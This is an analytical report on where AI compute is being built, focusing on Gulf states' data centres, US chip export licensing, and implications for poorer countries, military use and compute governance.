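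Planned data centres are becoming less concentrated in North America. Its share of the power in new proposals for sites above 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The combined share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Construction is a better guide to the next few years. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 23 GW being built worldwide in September 2025 was in the United States. This is close to the country's share of existing AI compute.

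### Europe, India and South Korea

Europe has far more AI compute than the Gulf today. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's total, which would have been 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That share may be too high for the end of 2026. Europe 2031 expects the continent to have about 2 GW by then, and it expects the world's capacity to grow 2.2-fold a year, to 66 GW, which would put Europe's share at 3%. Even 3% is more than eight times the high estimate of the Gulf's share.

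India and South Korea are closer to the Gulf's level. India's national AI programme has deployed about 38,000 GPUs or their equivalent, according to *From Crude to Compute*, a Middle East Institute report (Soliman, 2025). South Korea had no major publicly known AI cluster in operation in mid-2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). It has smaller ones. SK Telecom trained a government-backed Korean language model on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, which together have slightly more computing power than HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud had in September.

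| | TRG Datacenters' figure, 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Evidence of what exists | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.4 million (France only) | About 1 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 21 GW by 2031 |
| India | 1.2 million | 38,000 GPUs in the national programme | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | Small clusters only | 4 GW |
| UAE | 23.1 million | 17,000–126,000 H100-equivalents | 5 GW |
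| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 6,400–56,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 GW |

The last column comes from Europe 2031, which lists only gigawatt-scale projects for the four countries outside Europe. South Korea's 5.1 million H100-equivalents in TRG Datacenters' ranking must be mostly planned capacity, like the UAE's. The Indian figure leaves out private companies' chips, so India may well be ahead of the Gulf.

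Europe 2031 forecasts that the world outside the United States, China and Europe will reach about 11% of global computing power, or 33 GW, in 2030. If the Gulf built all its announced projects, it would have more than a quarter of those 33 GW.

### A third centre of compute?

Soliman argues that the six Gulf monarchies could together become a third major centre of compute, after the United States and China. He expects them to account for 5–10% of new AI GPUs over the next decade, and Europe for less than 5%.

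The announced projects fall short of his forecast, at least until 2030. The world would add about 270 GW between the start of 2026 and 2030, and the Gulf's 9.2 GW would be 3.4% of that. Reaching 5% would take 13.5 GW. HUMAIN's plans for 2034 could narrow the gap, but the rest of the world will also be building. Europe would come third and the Gulf fourth on the announced figures.

Soliman also assumes that the Gulf states will combine their national projects into a shared system. They have made little progress towards this. They use the link between their power grids mainly in emergencies, and it can carry 1.2 GW, less than a quarter of what the Abu Dhabi campus would need. Yasir Atalan of the think tank CSIS told EnterpriseAM that each state is still building its own infrastructure.

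Ownership is the bigger problem for the idea of a third centre. Soliman himself writes that the Gulf's compute would be commercially and technically aligned with American companies and would add to American capacity. If so, the Gulf would be a third location for compute but not an independent AI power, as China is.

An American tax on companies that build data centres abroad is more likely to shrink the Gulf's plans than to transfer them to local owners. Trump threatened such a tax on 20 November 2026, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), which suggests that it could speed up home-grown development in the Gulf. But foreign companies would own about 7 GW of the 9.2 GW in the first case for 2030. To replace the foreign companies' chips, Gulf companies would need American permission and about $200 billion at the prices in the earlier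 example.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare hosting compute with exporting oil. They think even a single-digit share of the world's supply would do real damage if its hosts could credibly take it offline. The Gulf's current share is too small for that. On the figures above, suppliers sold about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the Gulf's 182,000 equal just over two days' sales. The 3% in the first case for 2030 would equal about six weeks of worldwide growth. A sudden shutdown would hurt the companies renting those data centres, but the Gulf would lose their rent and probably its access to new chips.

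### Does wealth or US permission decide?

The Gulf states' wealth made little difference while the US government withheld permission. Their funds could have paid for hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024, but most of the chips arrived after the approvals of 2025. Money now matters more in the UAE, whose main buyers no longer need licences, than in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose buyers still do.

Among the countries that can buy American chips, wealth makes a large difference to how many they can buy. According to CNAS, the ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of the publicly disclosed investment in government-backed AI projects, and the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. Most other countries have disclosed a few hundred million dollars at most. $300 million buys about 5,400 GPUs if each costs $56,000, including its share of the server and network.

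CNAS's totals measure chips only loosely, because they mix plans, signed contracts and money already spent. The Abu Dhabi government cloud has a listed budget of $3.54 billion, but its 4,000 GPUs would cost about $224 million, or 6% of that. The rest presumably pays for software, services and other infrastructure.

A country can have money and permission to buy chips and still lack a major operational AI cluster. South Korea, Italy and Australia are rich American allies that don't face the Gulf's licensing problems, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found none in any of them. Slow power connections partly explain this. More than half of South Korea's recent grid upgrades have run late, and one transmission line to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule.

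The European Union has had similar trouble. In June 2025, it received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI computing centres. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips that same month and was running an estimated 100,000 GPUs by December, when the European Commission still hadn't asked for formal proposals.

Speed is the UAE's strongest advantage over other middle powers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. The estimate leaves out any delay from the war with Iran. A delay of 18 months would drop the UAE from the top two to fourth of the ten countries in their model. Stargate UAE was announced in May 2025, so the estimated 22 months would put its opening in March 2027. It has missed targets, but it isn't yet slow by international standards.

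The Gulf states' ability to compete depended on US permission, and for Saudi Arabia and Qatar it still does. States that have permission can order as many chips as their wealth allows, but those without enough electricity have to wait to use them.

### Poorer states

Gulf purchases take chips from other buyers if suppliers can't make more. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, examines whether sales to China do the same, and its answer depends on which parts of the supply chain are short. According to Europe 2031, factories are already working close to their limit.

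Poorer states would probably have received few of these chips even if the Gulf had not bought them. If the Gulf's 182,000 H100-equivalents had instead gone to other countries in proportion to their existing computing power, the United States and China would have received 82% of them. All other countries would have shared about 33,000, most of which would have gone to Europe and rich parts of Asia.

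Lack of money is a much bigger obstacle. The University of Cape Town is setting up a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, according to CNAS. At the price above, the whole grant would buy 75 GPUs with their servers. The university hopes to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third.

The Gulf could still help poorer countries by renting them compute. Soliman sees a market of more than 1.5 billion people in the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia. But being nearby is a weak selling point for AI services, and a ministry in Kenya can already rent chips in Europe. Gulf operators would have to offer lower prices, better terms or capacity that customers can't get elsewhere.

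There is little evidence yet that customers in low-income countries rent computing power from the Gulf, and no Gulf operator publishes its sales to these countries. Renting from the Gulf would also leave these customers dependent on two foreign governments, because the host state and the United States could each interrupt the service.

Scarcity could become more serious if the Gulf completes its announced projects. Other countries' 18% of 9.2 GW would be about 1.7 GW, more than the gigawatt-scale projects announced in most developing countries. But the new American rules may matter more to some developing countries than competition from the Gulf. In November 2026 the US extended its licence requirements to five more countries, including Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

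### Military and security use

Gulf states have several publicly known military AI projects. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, from the Riyadh research institute Rasanah, reports that the Emirati arms company EDGE is working with the American firm L3Harris on AI for defence and autonomous systems. Saudi Arabia has signed agreements with France to develop AI for defence, and Bahrain is building a maritime surveillance system with the British company SRT Marine Systems.

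Rasanah also describes wider use of AI in surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber defence across the region, but doesn't connect any of these uses to a particular data centre or set of chips. A drone or coastal radar may run its software on its own small processor, so a military AI project is not evidence that the armed forces are using G42's or HUMAIN's clusters.

Government use of large clusters is easier to document. CNAS lists public services and regulated industries as the intended users of Abu Dhabi's government cloud, and the emirate wants its government to be the first built fully around AI by 2027. These plans could include the police, but the published description doesn't mention them. No UAE government agency is publicly known to have used its right to import advanced chips without a licence.

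Anything beyond this is conjecture, including the idea that Gulf states are buying chips mainly for military purposes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a reasonable case that domestic compute is useful to armed forces, because a foreign provider could restrict access in a crisis. This explains why a government might want some chips, but not why it would want 5 GW. About ten B300s can hold a large open model, so an intelligence service could do a lot with a few hundred chips. A country's share of world compute is therefore a poor guide to its military use of AI.

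### Governing AI through chips

Some researchers and officials want to govern AI by controlling the chips it runs on, an approach called compute governance. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Nvidia and TSMC dominate the supply of advanced chips, so governments can impose conditions on a few suppliers instead of thousands of users.

Large training runs are harder to regulate when compute is spread across more countries, because more governments have to cooperate. If 72% of the chips are in the United States, an American law requiring safety tests before large training runs would cover most of the world's capacity. For data centres in Abu Dhabi, the US would have to rely on export conditions, its authority over American operators or an agreement with the UAE.

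Ownership offsets some of this, because American companies would own most of the Gulf's announced capacity and American law can reach them abroad. It offsets less for the capacity that Gulf companies own and operate themselves, which would be at most 2.2 GW in the first case for 2030, less than 1% of the world's total.

But a small share can still be enough to train a powerful model. If G42 linked its 35,000 licensed GB300s into one machine, it could match the computation behind Grok 4 in:

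$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{35{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{15}\ \text{operations per second} \times 0.3} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

That is about 110 days. G42 would also need the data and the expertise, and by 2026 Grok 4 was no longer among the strongest models. Even so, rules meant to catch dangerous training runs need to cover the largest cluster each state controls, however small its share of the world's chips. By 2030 the same share could amount to much more computing power. Epoch AI projects two million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for Stargate UAE. At that rate, 2.2 GW would be 4.4 million, nearly as much as Google owned at the end of 2025.

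Large Gulf data centres are at least easier to inspect than chips spread among many small buyers. The clearest evidence of leakage comes from trade through intermediaries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of the gap, but Juniewicz considers it consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled to China is more than three times the high estimates of the Gulf's entire stock.

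The UAE plans to split its campus into several protected sites, which would remove some of this advantage because inspectors would have more buildings to visit. American policy is also moving towards controlling who uses the chips, as with the November 2026 rule on remote access, so inspectors would need to check the operators' customer records as well as count the racks.

The UAE joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative in January 2026, and in November it was one of nine partners of the United States that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to The National. Chiara Spina of the business school INSEAD told the newspaper that exceptionally safe data centres could give the UAE a competitive advantage. Safer data centres could help compute governance only if outsiders could see the inspection results, which are unpublished.
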